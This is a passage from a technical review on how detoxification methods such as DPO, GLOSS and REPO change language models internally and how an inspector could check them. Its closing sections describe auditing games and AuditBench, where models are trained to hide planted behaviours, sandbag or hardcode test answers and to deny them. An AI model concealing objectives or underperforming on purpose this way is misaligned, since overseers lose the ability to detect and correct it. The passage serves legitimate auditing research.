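| | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
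| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's effect from all four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Another table in the paper lists Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise the last figure to 129%. In Llama, patching the roughly 61,000 TP neurons lowered toxicity no further than patching the 256 most toxic-aligned ones. Most of the reduction in Llama came only when the other groups were also patched.

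The four groups are a way of sorting neurons, not four separate mechanisms. Any neuron that lowers the projection must fall into one of them, because the value vector and the activation can each have only two signs. The experiment shows that neurons outside TP account for much of the effect. The patch unsurprisingly exceeded DPO in two models, since it copies the changes that reduce toxicity and leaves out those that increase it.

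The patch could also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to DPO, because it fixes half of the model's neurons at their average activations, which stops them from responding to the text. A good control would fix the same neurons at their averages from the original model. Yang and colleagues did not report this control, but they did patch all the neurons that had moved towards toxicity. Toxicity rose in all four models, for instance from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma. Both patches stop neurons from responding but have opposite effects, so the direction of the change evidently matters.

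They also tried to imitate DPO without activations from a detoxified model. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which equals or beats DPO in every model. However, when the models continued Wikipedia sentences, their output overlapped somewhat less with the original text. Tiny changes across many neurons are therefore enough to detoxify a model, though DPO might still work differently.

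### Why half of the neurons move towards toxicity

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons had a lower projection onto the toxicity probe, and the other 42% to 48% had a higher one. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the probabilities of whole answers, so it doesn't penalise a neuron for pushing towards toxicity as long as the others outweigh it.

The offset suggests why so many neurons move the wrong way. When the stream shifts by δ, the activation of an ungated neuron changes by approximately

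Δm_i ≈ σ′(k_i · x) (k_i · δ)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Whether the activation rises or falls therefore depends mostly on the neuron's key, while the effect of that change on toxicity depends on its value vector. If the two are nearly unrelated for most neurons, about half will move each way. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation.

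A slight majority of neurons moving away from toxicity can produce a large net effect, even if the bias is invisible in any one neuron. In Mistral, 51.98% of 458,752 neurons moved away from toxicity and 48.02% moved towards it. If every neuron moved by one unit, the net movement would be about 18,000 units away from toxicity. If each neuron instead moved one unit in a random direction, the net movement would typically be only about √458,752, or 680 units. This comparison is rough because real neurons move by different amounts and not independently.

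Yang and colleagues describe DPO as balancing opposing effects across the network. That wording suggests more coordination than their data require, and in an appendix they call the activation shifts largely random. A simpler reading is that DPO adds a small bias to a large number of incidental activation changes.

The bias is somewhat uneven, however. In GPT-2, Gemma and Mistral, TP neurons dominate the top of the ranking by Δ_i, and AN neurons become more important further down. The reduction also tends to grow in later layers, though this may be partly because the probe comes from the last layer.

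### One direction or several

All of these neuron counts assume that toxicity is a single direction, which Yang and colleagues themselves doubt. They applied SVD to the value vectors of 128 toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2, and the three main directions promoted different things: strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. Of all the value vectors in the model, 74.7% pointed along at least one of these directions and against at least one other. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had become less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another. They kept the single probe because they could not sort neurons into consistent groups with three directions.

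Those percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. Three random signs all match only 25% of the time, so a value vector unrelated to toxicity has a 75% chance of mixed signs. This suggests that most neurons have no meaningful relation to toxicity, and that "toxic-aligned" often means only that a number close to zero happens to be positive. The label is informative for the few hundred top-ranked neurons but mostly uninformative for the other tens of thousands.

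Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, go further and argue that toxic neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. When they set the activations of the 500 neurons most aligned with toxicity to zero, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the model can rebuild toxic output from the remaining vectors, including those labeled non-toxic.

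The main evidence for this is that the sign of an activation can reverse a neuron's effect. Neuron 1307 in layer 11 of GPT-2 counts as non-toxic, but it promotes "damn", "darn" and "freaking" when its activation is negative. Yang and colleagues list the same neuron among their anti-toxic examples. In Qwen3, flipping activation signs to make every neuron push away from the toxic direction brought toxicity close to zero.

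After 500 neurons are removed, the remaining ones could still combine to rebuild toxic output. GPT-2 has 98,304 value vectors and its residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions, so the remaining vectors can produce almost any direction. It is less clear whether the model does this. Removing the 500 neurons may have had little effect because other neurons were already producing most of the toxicity.

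Duan and colleagues also argue that the toxic directions are the same throughout the model. They took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the average activations of harmless text in the first and last layers. The sums promoted obscenities when read through the logit lens. But the logit lens is a linear projection, so adding a large enough multiple of a vector that promotes obscenities will give this result at any layer. Their comparison of directions extracted separately from each layer is better evidence. Some neighbouring layers, such as 13 and 14 in GPT-2, had nearly identical directions, while others differed. Directions from the earliest and latest layers often promoted no toxic words.

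From this they developed a method called GLOSS, which removes a shared toxic subspace from the weights:

1. Run the model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, record the difference in each MLP layer's output, and use SVD to extract the main directions.
2. Score each direction by how many of its top tokens are on a list of bad words, and keep those that score well above average.
3. Combine the remaining directions into a small set of perpendicular vectors u_1, …, u_r, each of length one.
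4. Remove these directions from the output weights W of the MLP layers, usually from the middle layers onwards:

   W_clean = (I − Σ_j u_j u_jᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix. After step 4, no neuron in an edited layer can add anything to the stream along the removed directions, whatever the sign of its activation. The removed subspace had 5 to 14 dimensions, less than 0.5% of the stream's dimensions. The table lists toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. In the control, Duan and colleagues removed a random subspace of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one.

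| Model | Original | DPO | Toxic subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.262 | 0.473 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 0.473 |

The random control makes this the most convincing experiment in the paper. A few directions carry a large part of the toxicity that the classifier detects. But at least half of the original score remained in most of the models, so either the subspace is incomplete or other parts of the model contribute. The word list in step 2 favours directions for obscenities and sexual terms and could miss abuse in polite language. The experiment also doesn't show that DPO acts on this subspace, because Duan and colleagues did not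 measure how DPO changed it.

### Attention heads

The neuron and subspace studies look for toxicity in the MLP layers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, look for it in the attention heads instead. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P( Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0 )

Z indicates whether a feature of the head's output is present, and Y(Z = z) indicates whether the text would be toxic if Z were set to z. A high PNS means the text would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the PNS. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and an estimate of what all the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style. They don't claim that this fully identifies cause and effect, and they test the ranking of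 heads by switching heads off.

Switching off the 36 highest-ranked of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 attention heads lowered toxicity from 0.2499 to 0.2088, a drop of 16.4%, and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off 36 heads chosen by how accurately a probe could detect toxicity in them lowered toxicity by only 4.3% and raised perplexity to 30.5. Here too, the probe found information that the model may not be using to produce toxic text.

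Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads. Training 18 heads reduced toxicity to 0.2200, but training 36 reduced it only to 0.2305. Both drops are smaller than the ±0.034 they report for the original model's score, so the evidence for them is weak. The training objective rewards heads for predicting toxicity better, although the researchers describe the method as unlearning toxic representations. In a plot of one head's activations, toxic and non-toxic texts were further apart after fine-tuning. This training seems to concentrate information about toxicity in a few heads, whereas DPO spreads its changes thinly.

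The test sentences came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hateful but not obscene. The attention heads that matter for such statements may be largely unrelated to the neurons that promote swear words.

### Similar toxicity, different use of the prompt

Two detoxified models can also have similar toxicity scores but respond to their prompts differently. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on counter-narratives (reasoned replies to hateful messages). The other was reinforcement learning with a hate speech classifier as the reward model. On toxic prompts, the share of toxic completions from RedPajama fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. For Falcon, it fell from 0.10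 to 0.08 with either method.

Scalena and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how strongly each prompt token influenced each word of the answer. Fine-tuning raised the entropy of these influences, meaning that they were spread more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. One explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned to object to hateful remarks in general terms, which depends less on any particular word. For example, in response to an insult about a woman called Joanna, the fine-tuned RedPajama objected to the insult, while the version trained by reinforcement learning described Joanna's character.

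The study is short and preliminary. The two methods used different training signals, so the difference may come from the counter-narratives rather than supervised fine-tuning itself. Even so, an inspector can't assume that two models with the same toxicity score have changed in the same way.

### How the accounts fit together

Lee and colleagues agree with Yang and colleagues that DPO barely changes the weights, leaves the toxic neurons in place and spreads its changes over much of the network, but they disagree about how those changes reduce toxicity. The offset δ can keep toxic neurons in later layers from activating, as Lee and colleagues propose. It can also shift the residual stream away from the toxicity direction, so that the final layer gives toxic words lower scores even if no toxic neuron changes. Yang and colleagues' patching suggests that keeping toxic neurons from activating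 accounts for a quarter of the effect or less.

The reactivation test doesn't settle this disagreement, because strengthening seven toxic neurons could bring the insults back even if quieting them had contributed little to detoxification, just as turning up a heater can warm a room that someone cooled by opening a window.

The subspace account is easier to reconcile with the four groups. The neurons' contributions along a direction add up to the MLP layers' total contribution along it, so the two approaches can describe the same change at different levels. They still differ on whether one direction is enough. The total is easier to interpret than the individual contributions, which is a reason for an inspector not to rely only on explanations of individual toxic neurons.

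CausalDetox and the subspace experiments mainly show where toxicity comes from, while the two DPO studies show what training changed, which can be elsewhere in the model. A head might be essential for producing hateful text yet unchanged by DPO, if DPO counteracts its output later in the model. None of these studies measured how much of DPO's effect passes through attention. Subtracting the patching results from the total effect doesn't give that figure either, because the four groups' combined effect exceeds the total in two models.

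### Larger models and other methods

The toxic neurons' share of DPO's effect varies too much between models for the GPT-2 result to be a general estimate. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since Mistral and Llama have the same number of layers and neurons, but the share was 16% in one and 3.1% in the other. Lee and colleagues' explanation of the offset also depends on most neurons having slightly negative activations, which is true of GPT-2 but not of the gated models. The largest model in any of these studies has 14 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues used it to test their own method, not to examine what DPO had done inside it.

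Both DPO studies trained base models on the same artificial pairs of Wikipedia continuations, which also limits their conclusions. Developers of chat models usually train for many goals at once, including refusing harmful requests, and a model might implement refusal through quite different components.

DPO training set-ups vary between studies. Yang and colleagues used up to 24,576 pairs and an additional penalty for drifting from the original model, whose strength they tuned for each model. Duan and colleagues used 2,000 pairs and, for larger models, trained only small add-on matrices. DPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity by 51% in the first study and 36% in the second. The changes inside the model may have differed too, but only Yang and colleagues looked at them.

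Yang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the changes small and scattered. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning without such a penalty produced localised changes in late layers. If they are right, supervised detoxification could produce more concentrated changes than DPO does. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar neuron groups after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but have not tested this. To test the penalty's effect directly, researchers could detoxify several copies of one model on the same data, varying only the strength of the penalty, and measure how many neurons it takes to reproduce half of the effect in each copy.

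## Inspecting a detoxified model: a worked example

No one appears to have published a run of the full pipeline on a detoxified model. Yang and colleagues came closest by studying GPT-2 medium before and after DPO, but they compared and patched neurons without generating or scoring explanations. Two 2025 papers use automatically written explanations for related purposes. *Breaking Bad Tokens*, by Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, uses them to choose SAE features for steering models away from toxic text. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* uses a language model to check, based on these explanations, which features in a safety fine-tuning method relate to safety.

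We can reconstruct only part of an inspection of GPT-2 medium from published measurements. These cover the model's behaviour, weights and activations, and the effects of patching. We have to infer from them what the explainer and scorer would return.

### Measuring the behaviour first

The inspector first has to use a classifier to confirm that the detoxified model is less toxic. Perspective API will remain in service until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February, so new users already need an alternative, such as the open-source Detoxify. Both classifiers gave GPT-2 medium less than half its original toxicity score after DPO.

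Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the classifier has the same name. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without giving version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. An inspector should therefore score both models with one fixed version of a classifier and keep the scored texts. Detoxify makes this easier because anyone can store a copy of it.

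Switching to Detoxify probably changes little else. Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the two classifiers on one set of outputs from Gemma 2 2B. But Detoxify learned from comments that Jigsaw released, so the two may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

Toxicity classifiers often mistake the mention of a group for abuse. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a classifier from Detoxify's developer. It gave a toxicity score of 0.68 to a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a Muslim man.

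Dialect has a similar effect. Ghimire also scored 10,000 tweets in African American English, which averaged 0.279, and 10,000 in standard American English, which averaged 0.148. A model had assigned the dialects, and nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, so part of this gap could reflect their content. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews several earlier studies that found the same bias. It also cites a test of four classifiers on harmless sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about their own group. The classifiers got only 18% to 40% of these right, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly.

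Classifiers also miss abuse that contains no offensive words. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), some models had low Detoxify scores while their answers portrayed speakers of African American English as lazy or unintelligent. Sabadin and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to classifiers classifying messages by their wording rather than by what they do. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart.

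A detoxified model could therefore improve its score by avoiding any mention of gay people, or by replacing slurs with polite stereotypes. The GPT-2 experiments are especially prone to this problem because they use the same labels at several stages. Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on Jigsaw's comments and used it to steer the rejected answers towards toxicity. Yang and colleagues then graded the results with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw's data. If the labels mark a dialect as toxic, DPO may train the model to avoid it, the probe may classify the neurons that produce it as toxic, and Detoxify will score the resulting model as less toxic.

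The inspector can give both models harmless prompts that mention identity groups or use African American English, and count how often the detoxified model changes the subject. People who don't know which model wrote which text can label a sample of the outputs as abusive or not. With 200 outputs per model, a fall in abusive texts from 30% to 15% would be clear, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, but a fall from 30% to 25% could easily be chance.

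### What the explanations would miss

For the first stage of the pipeline, the inspector can use the 1,199 prompts from the DPO studies, each continued for 20 tokens. The continuations total 23,980 tokens and produce about 2.4 billion neuron activations per model, few enough to store them all. Both models should process the same continuations, along with some harmless text for comparison.

Comparing the weights would show almost no difference, since every parameter has a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models. The explanations would probably change just as little. For example, neuron 770 of layer 19 promotes obscenities and became less active after DPO, but its value vector is nearly the same in both models, so an explanation of its output would be the same too.

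An explanation of the neuron's inputs could also stay the same, because the usual format does not show changes in activation strength. Bills and colleagues' method rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the neuron reaches 6, 5 and 4 on three tokens in the original model, the explainer receives 10, 8 and 7. If DPO halves these activations and the inspector rescales each model separately, the explainer receives the same numbers. The simulation score would not change either, because it is a correlation and does not depend on scale.

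Using one scale for both models solves this problem for large changes. But Yang and colleagues found that most neurons changed only slightly, with an average shift between 0.66% and 16.71% depending on the model. Rounding to whole numbers would remove many of these shifts, and a single neuron's scores vary too much between draws to reveal such small shifts.

Another problem is that most of the relevant activity in GPT-2 is negative. About 90% of the 57,501 neurons that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO had a negative average activation before DPO. Even most of the 100 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe averaged slightly below zero in both models. The explainer never receives these negative activations, because the pipeline selects the highest activations and sets negative values to zero.

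Collecting the most negative activations and explaining them separately makes sense for gated neurons, but would be of little use here. GPT-2's activation function reaches its minimum of about −0.17 when k · x is about −0.75, and returns towards zero when k · x is lower still. The most negative activations therefore come from texts that match the neuron's key neither well nor especially badly. These texts probably have nothing in common that a person would recognise. The negative activations matter to the output only because there are so many of them.

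An inspector might still search the finished explanations for words such as "insult" or "profanity" and investigate the neurons they describe. Yang and colleagues similarly selected toxic neurons by the tokens those neurons promote, and found 59 in GPT-2. A report that DPO reduced the activation of those 59 neurons could be correct and still leave about four fifths of DPO's effect unexplained.

A search for toxic labels also covers only one end of the range of alignment with toxicity. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* plots how much neurons' activations changed against their alignment with a toxicity probe. For DPO and two other methods, activations changed most in neurons that point either along the probe or in the opposite direction. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found between alignment and the change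 in activation, because they used signed changes, and a correlation can miss a pattern that is symmetrical around zero.

### Adding up the small changes

Since the individual changes are so small, the inspector should measure their sum. For each layer ℓ, this is

D_ℓ = (average MLP output before DPO − average MLP output after DPO) · w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. A positive D_ℓ means the layer pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity than it used to. Because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, D_ℓ equals the sum of all 4,096 individual changes, apart from any change in the layer's bias. The inspector gets 24 numbers for the whole model and needs no explanations to compute them. The same formula works for attention layers.

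In Yang and colleagues' data, the first ten or so layers contributed almost nothing to the net change, so an inspector would concentrate on the later ones. Training a separate probe for each layer would show how much of this pattern comes from using a last-layer probe.

The inspector could fine-tune another copy of GPT-2 with DPO on pairs that differ only in something harmless, such as formality, to find out how much D_ℓ changes without detoxification. Repeating the calculation with a direction that doesn't depend on Jigsaw's labels would also help. Yang and colleagues constructed one by averaging the embeddings of five swear words and subtracting the average for five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". Changing 55% of GPT-2's neurons by 1% each according to this direction lowered toxicity to 0.282, compared with 0.203 for the probe. So the result does not depend entirely on the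 probe, although a direction made from swear words is even less likely than the probe to capture polite abuse.

D_ℓ measures a change in direction but not how that change affects the text. To measure the effect, the inspector has to patch whole groups of neurons. Patching all four of Yang and colleagues' groups lowered GPT-2's toxicity more than DPO did, but it also reduced the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real text from 0.193 to 0.170. With DPO, the overlap was 0.195.

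The opposite patch, which used the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853 but also raised its perplexity from about 22 to over 400. The score is weak evidence about toxicity when the model is this damaged. In Gemma, the same control raised toxicity without raising perplexity, so the result there is much better evidence. Inspectors should report text quality next to the toxicity score.

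### Steering features labelled toxic

Goyal and colleagues' experiments show how an inspector could use explanations more productively. They ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and selected the features that activated most strongly or on the most tokens. They then read the features' explanations on Neuronpedia and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer.

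To steer with a feature, they subtracted its direction d from the residual stream:

x′ = x − s · a_max · d

Here a_max is the feature's highest recorded activation, and the strength s ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. With one feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, toxicity fell almost to zero at a strength of 2. However, GPT-4o mini judged 250 continuations and rated nearly all the text incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity, by contrast, fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5 while its text remained about as fluent as before.

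An inspector who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed the incoherence that steering caused in GPT-2. At the highest steering strength, accuracy stayed roughly the same on most of the seven tests. The largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Steering GPT-2 small only on texts that activated a toxic feature preserved more of its fluency but reduced toxicity less. In Gemma, steering with the best single feature from a larger SAE left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from a smaller SAE, apparently because the larger SAE had split the concept into several narrower features. Steering with all the toxic features together reduced the difference to 0.01. A feature labelled "profanity" may therefore represent only part of what the model does with profanity.

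Goyal and colleagues also set the toxic features to zero, which lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Zeroing gives better evidence of what the features normally contribute than constant steering does, because steering subtracts a large amount on every token, even where the feature is inactive.

Showing that toxicity can be both lowered and raised is more convincing than showing a drop alone, because incoherent text lowers a toxicity score but is less likely to raise it. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, amplifying safety-related features reduced toxicity on harmful prompts by up to 32%, and weakening them increased it.

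Neither study steered a model both before and after DPO. To do this for GPT-2 medium, the inspector would need an SAE that reconstructs both models' activations well, and would then subtract the same amount of each toxic feature in both models and compare the effects. Based on the neuron measurements, DPO most likely made the features less active without changing their effect per unit.

### Four claims that need different evidence

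The report at the end of an inspection should keep four claims apart.

| Claim | Evidence needed | GPT-2 medium after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The output is less toxic | the same prompts and classifier version for both models, human labels, and a check on text quality | supported by two classifiers, mainly for openly abusive text |
| A component changed | its activations in both models on the same texts, compared with the change after harmless fine-tuning | many toxic neurons became less active, though their weights barely moved |
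| That change caused the drop | patching that component alone, with a control patch of similar size | 256 toxic neurons reproduce about a quarter of the effect, and the four large groups reproduce all of it |
| The capability is gone | several different attempts to bring it back, all unsuccessful | contradicted, since toxicity returns in tests |

A high explanation score is not evidence for any of these claims. It is also easy to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. For example, "DPO reduced toxicity by quieting neuron 770" combines the first three claims, but the published measurements support only the first two for that neuron.

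The inspector can also test whether the explanations improve the final judgement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a set-up in which one language model reads a prompt and a second model's answer, then judges whether the second model is toxic. The first model does this with and without explanations of the most important SAE features. Running this test on GPT-2 before and after DPO would show whether the explanations add anything to what the answers already reveal.

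### Suppression or removal

The model's ordinary predictions provide some evidence that DPO leaves the capability in place. Lee and colleagues list the five most likely next words for three prompts, including "You are such a piece of". The original GPT-2 continued each prompt with the same obscenity. After DPO, the model's top predictions were harmless words such as "work", but the obscenity was still among the top five every time. Yang and colleagues describe such capabilities as "thinly masked". Suppressed toxicity can return after further training, in response to adversarial prompts, or when someone alters the model's activations.

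Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization, or REPO, is an attempt at removal, published in February 2026. It uses the same preference pairs as Lee and colleagues but works on the model's activations, whereas DPO works on the probabilities of answers. A small network called the discriminator reads the last layer's activation at each token and estimates the probability q that the text is a toxic continuation. Its loss is

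L_dom = −average over tokens of [ d log q + (1 − d) log(1 − q) ]

where d is 1 for toxic continuations and 0 for harmless ones. The discriminator learns to make this loss small, while the language model learns to make it large. If the discriminator can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

A model could achieve this by making all its activations meaningless. To prevent that, REPO also penalises changes on harmless text. The language model minimises

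α L_retain − (1 − α) L_dom

L_retain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' next-token probabilities on harmless continuations, and α sets the balance. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activation, so if a toxic continuation led to the same activation as a harmless one, the model would be no more likely to produce toxic text after it than after the harmless one.

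The REPO study tested models again after relearning, a little further training that might bring the toxicity back. It also used adversarial prompts and a test that alters the activations. The table gives average Perspective toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. The original GPT-2 medium scored 0.513, and the original Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Model and method | After detoxification | After relearning on toxic text | With adversarial prompts | With altered activations |
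|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

Relearning undid 46% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium and 29% of REPO's. In Gemma, it undid 25% and 15%, respectively. Using Lee and colleagues' lower starting value of 0.453 for GPT-2 would raise its percentages to 58% and 36%, so relearning undid a smaller share of REPO's reduction either way. Further training on harmless text raised toxicity by at most 0.013 in three of the four models. But in the DPO version of Gemma, it raised toxicity to 0.304, as much as relearning on toxic text did.

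REPO's clearest advantage was against adversarial prompts, which pushed the DPO version of GPT-2 above the original model's toxicity but had almost no effect on the REPO version. When the test altered GPT-2's activations, however, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.315 and 0.308. REPO therefore makes toxicity harder to recover, but the results do not show that it erases toxicity. The relearning figures are averages of only three runs, and Perspective was the study's only measure of toxicity.

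The internal measurements fit this reading. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, especially from the middle layers onwards, but the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons still had cosine similarities close to 1 with the originals. These neurons' activations changed much more under REPO than under DPO. In the plotted example, REPO's changes were concentrated on the toxic tokens, while DPO's were smaller and spread over more of the text. A pipeline that explains single neurons would probably find more changes in a REPO model than in a DPO model, although the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text if something activated them.

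To find out whether the REPO model retains information about toxicity, an inspector should train new probes on every layer. REPO's discriminator read only the last layer, so earlier layers may still distinguish toxic text, and a differently trained probe may succeed where the discriminator failed. However, the probe results would not establish how the model behaves. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning meant to make the output less toxic made toxic and harmless inputs easier to tell apart.

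Complete removal might not be desirable anyway. Goyal and colleagues argue that a model should stop producing abuse but keep its knowledge of abusive language. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B why racial slurs are harmful and where certain swear words come from. With steering, the model answered much as before, but garbled or censored some of the offensive words. An inspector should therefore test a model's ability to recognise abuse separately from its tendency to produce it, and state which one a claim of removal refers to.

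## Testing the whole pipeline against known answers

An inspection can reach the wrong conclusion even if every explanation in it is accurate. For example, an inspector could explain GPT-2's toxic neurons correctly but wrongly conclude that reducing their activity accounts for most of the detoxification. The mistake would be in how the inspector chose components and combined the evidence, which scores for individual components don't measure.

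To test a whole inspection, researchers need a model whose correct diagnosis they already know. They usually plant a behaviour in a model, which is then called a model organism, and ask someone who hasn't been told what the behaviour is to find it.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models and challenged four teams to find what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams detected the hidden objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model. The successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so this exercise does not show how much the internals contributed.

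Anthropic later released an open replication of the model, which resists attempts to expose its objective through conversation. Anthropic's researchers found a feature connected with exploiting the biases. They didn't run the game on this version, so they don't know whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents. Their investigator agent won 13% of the time, according to an online summary.

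Auditing games that include harmless models also measure false alarms. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. In a game by Anthropic with three planted saboteurs and two harmless models, a human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs. However, these saboteurs did not try to hide, and someone who knew there were three would have had a one in ten chance of identifying them all by guessing.

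### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, repeatable test from copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or hardcoding the answers to programming tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, either by having it imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

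The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tools, which used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as passages for the target to continue as plain text. These tools did not use the target's internals.

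The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and evasive answers, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO-trained models. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, as the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort on these.

SAE features helped the agent find one behaviour but not another. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the features. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the features correctly pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked only generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They think it may narrow as agents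 improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models.

Ten guesses per run is generous. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. None of the internal tools compared the target with the original Llama, the first thing an inspector of a fine-tuned model would do.

The known answers can also be wrong, because a model may not reliably show the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven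 models passed. An agent that finds no hidden behaviour in one of the other six may therefore be right.

### Answers the agent may already know

Published findings can also serve as an answer key, but an agent may have read them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) that researchers had already explained. The agent ran its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

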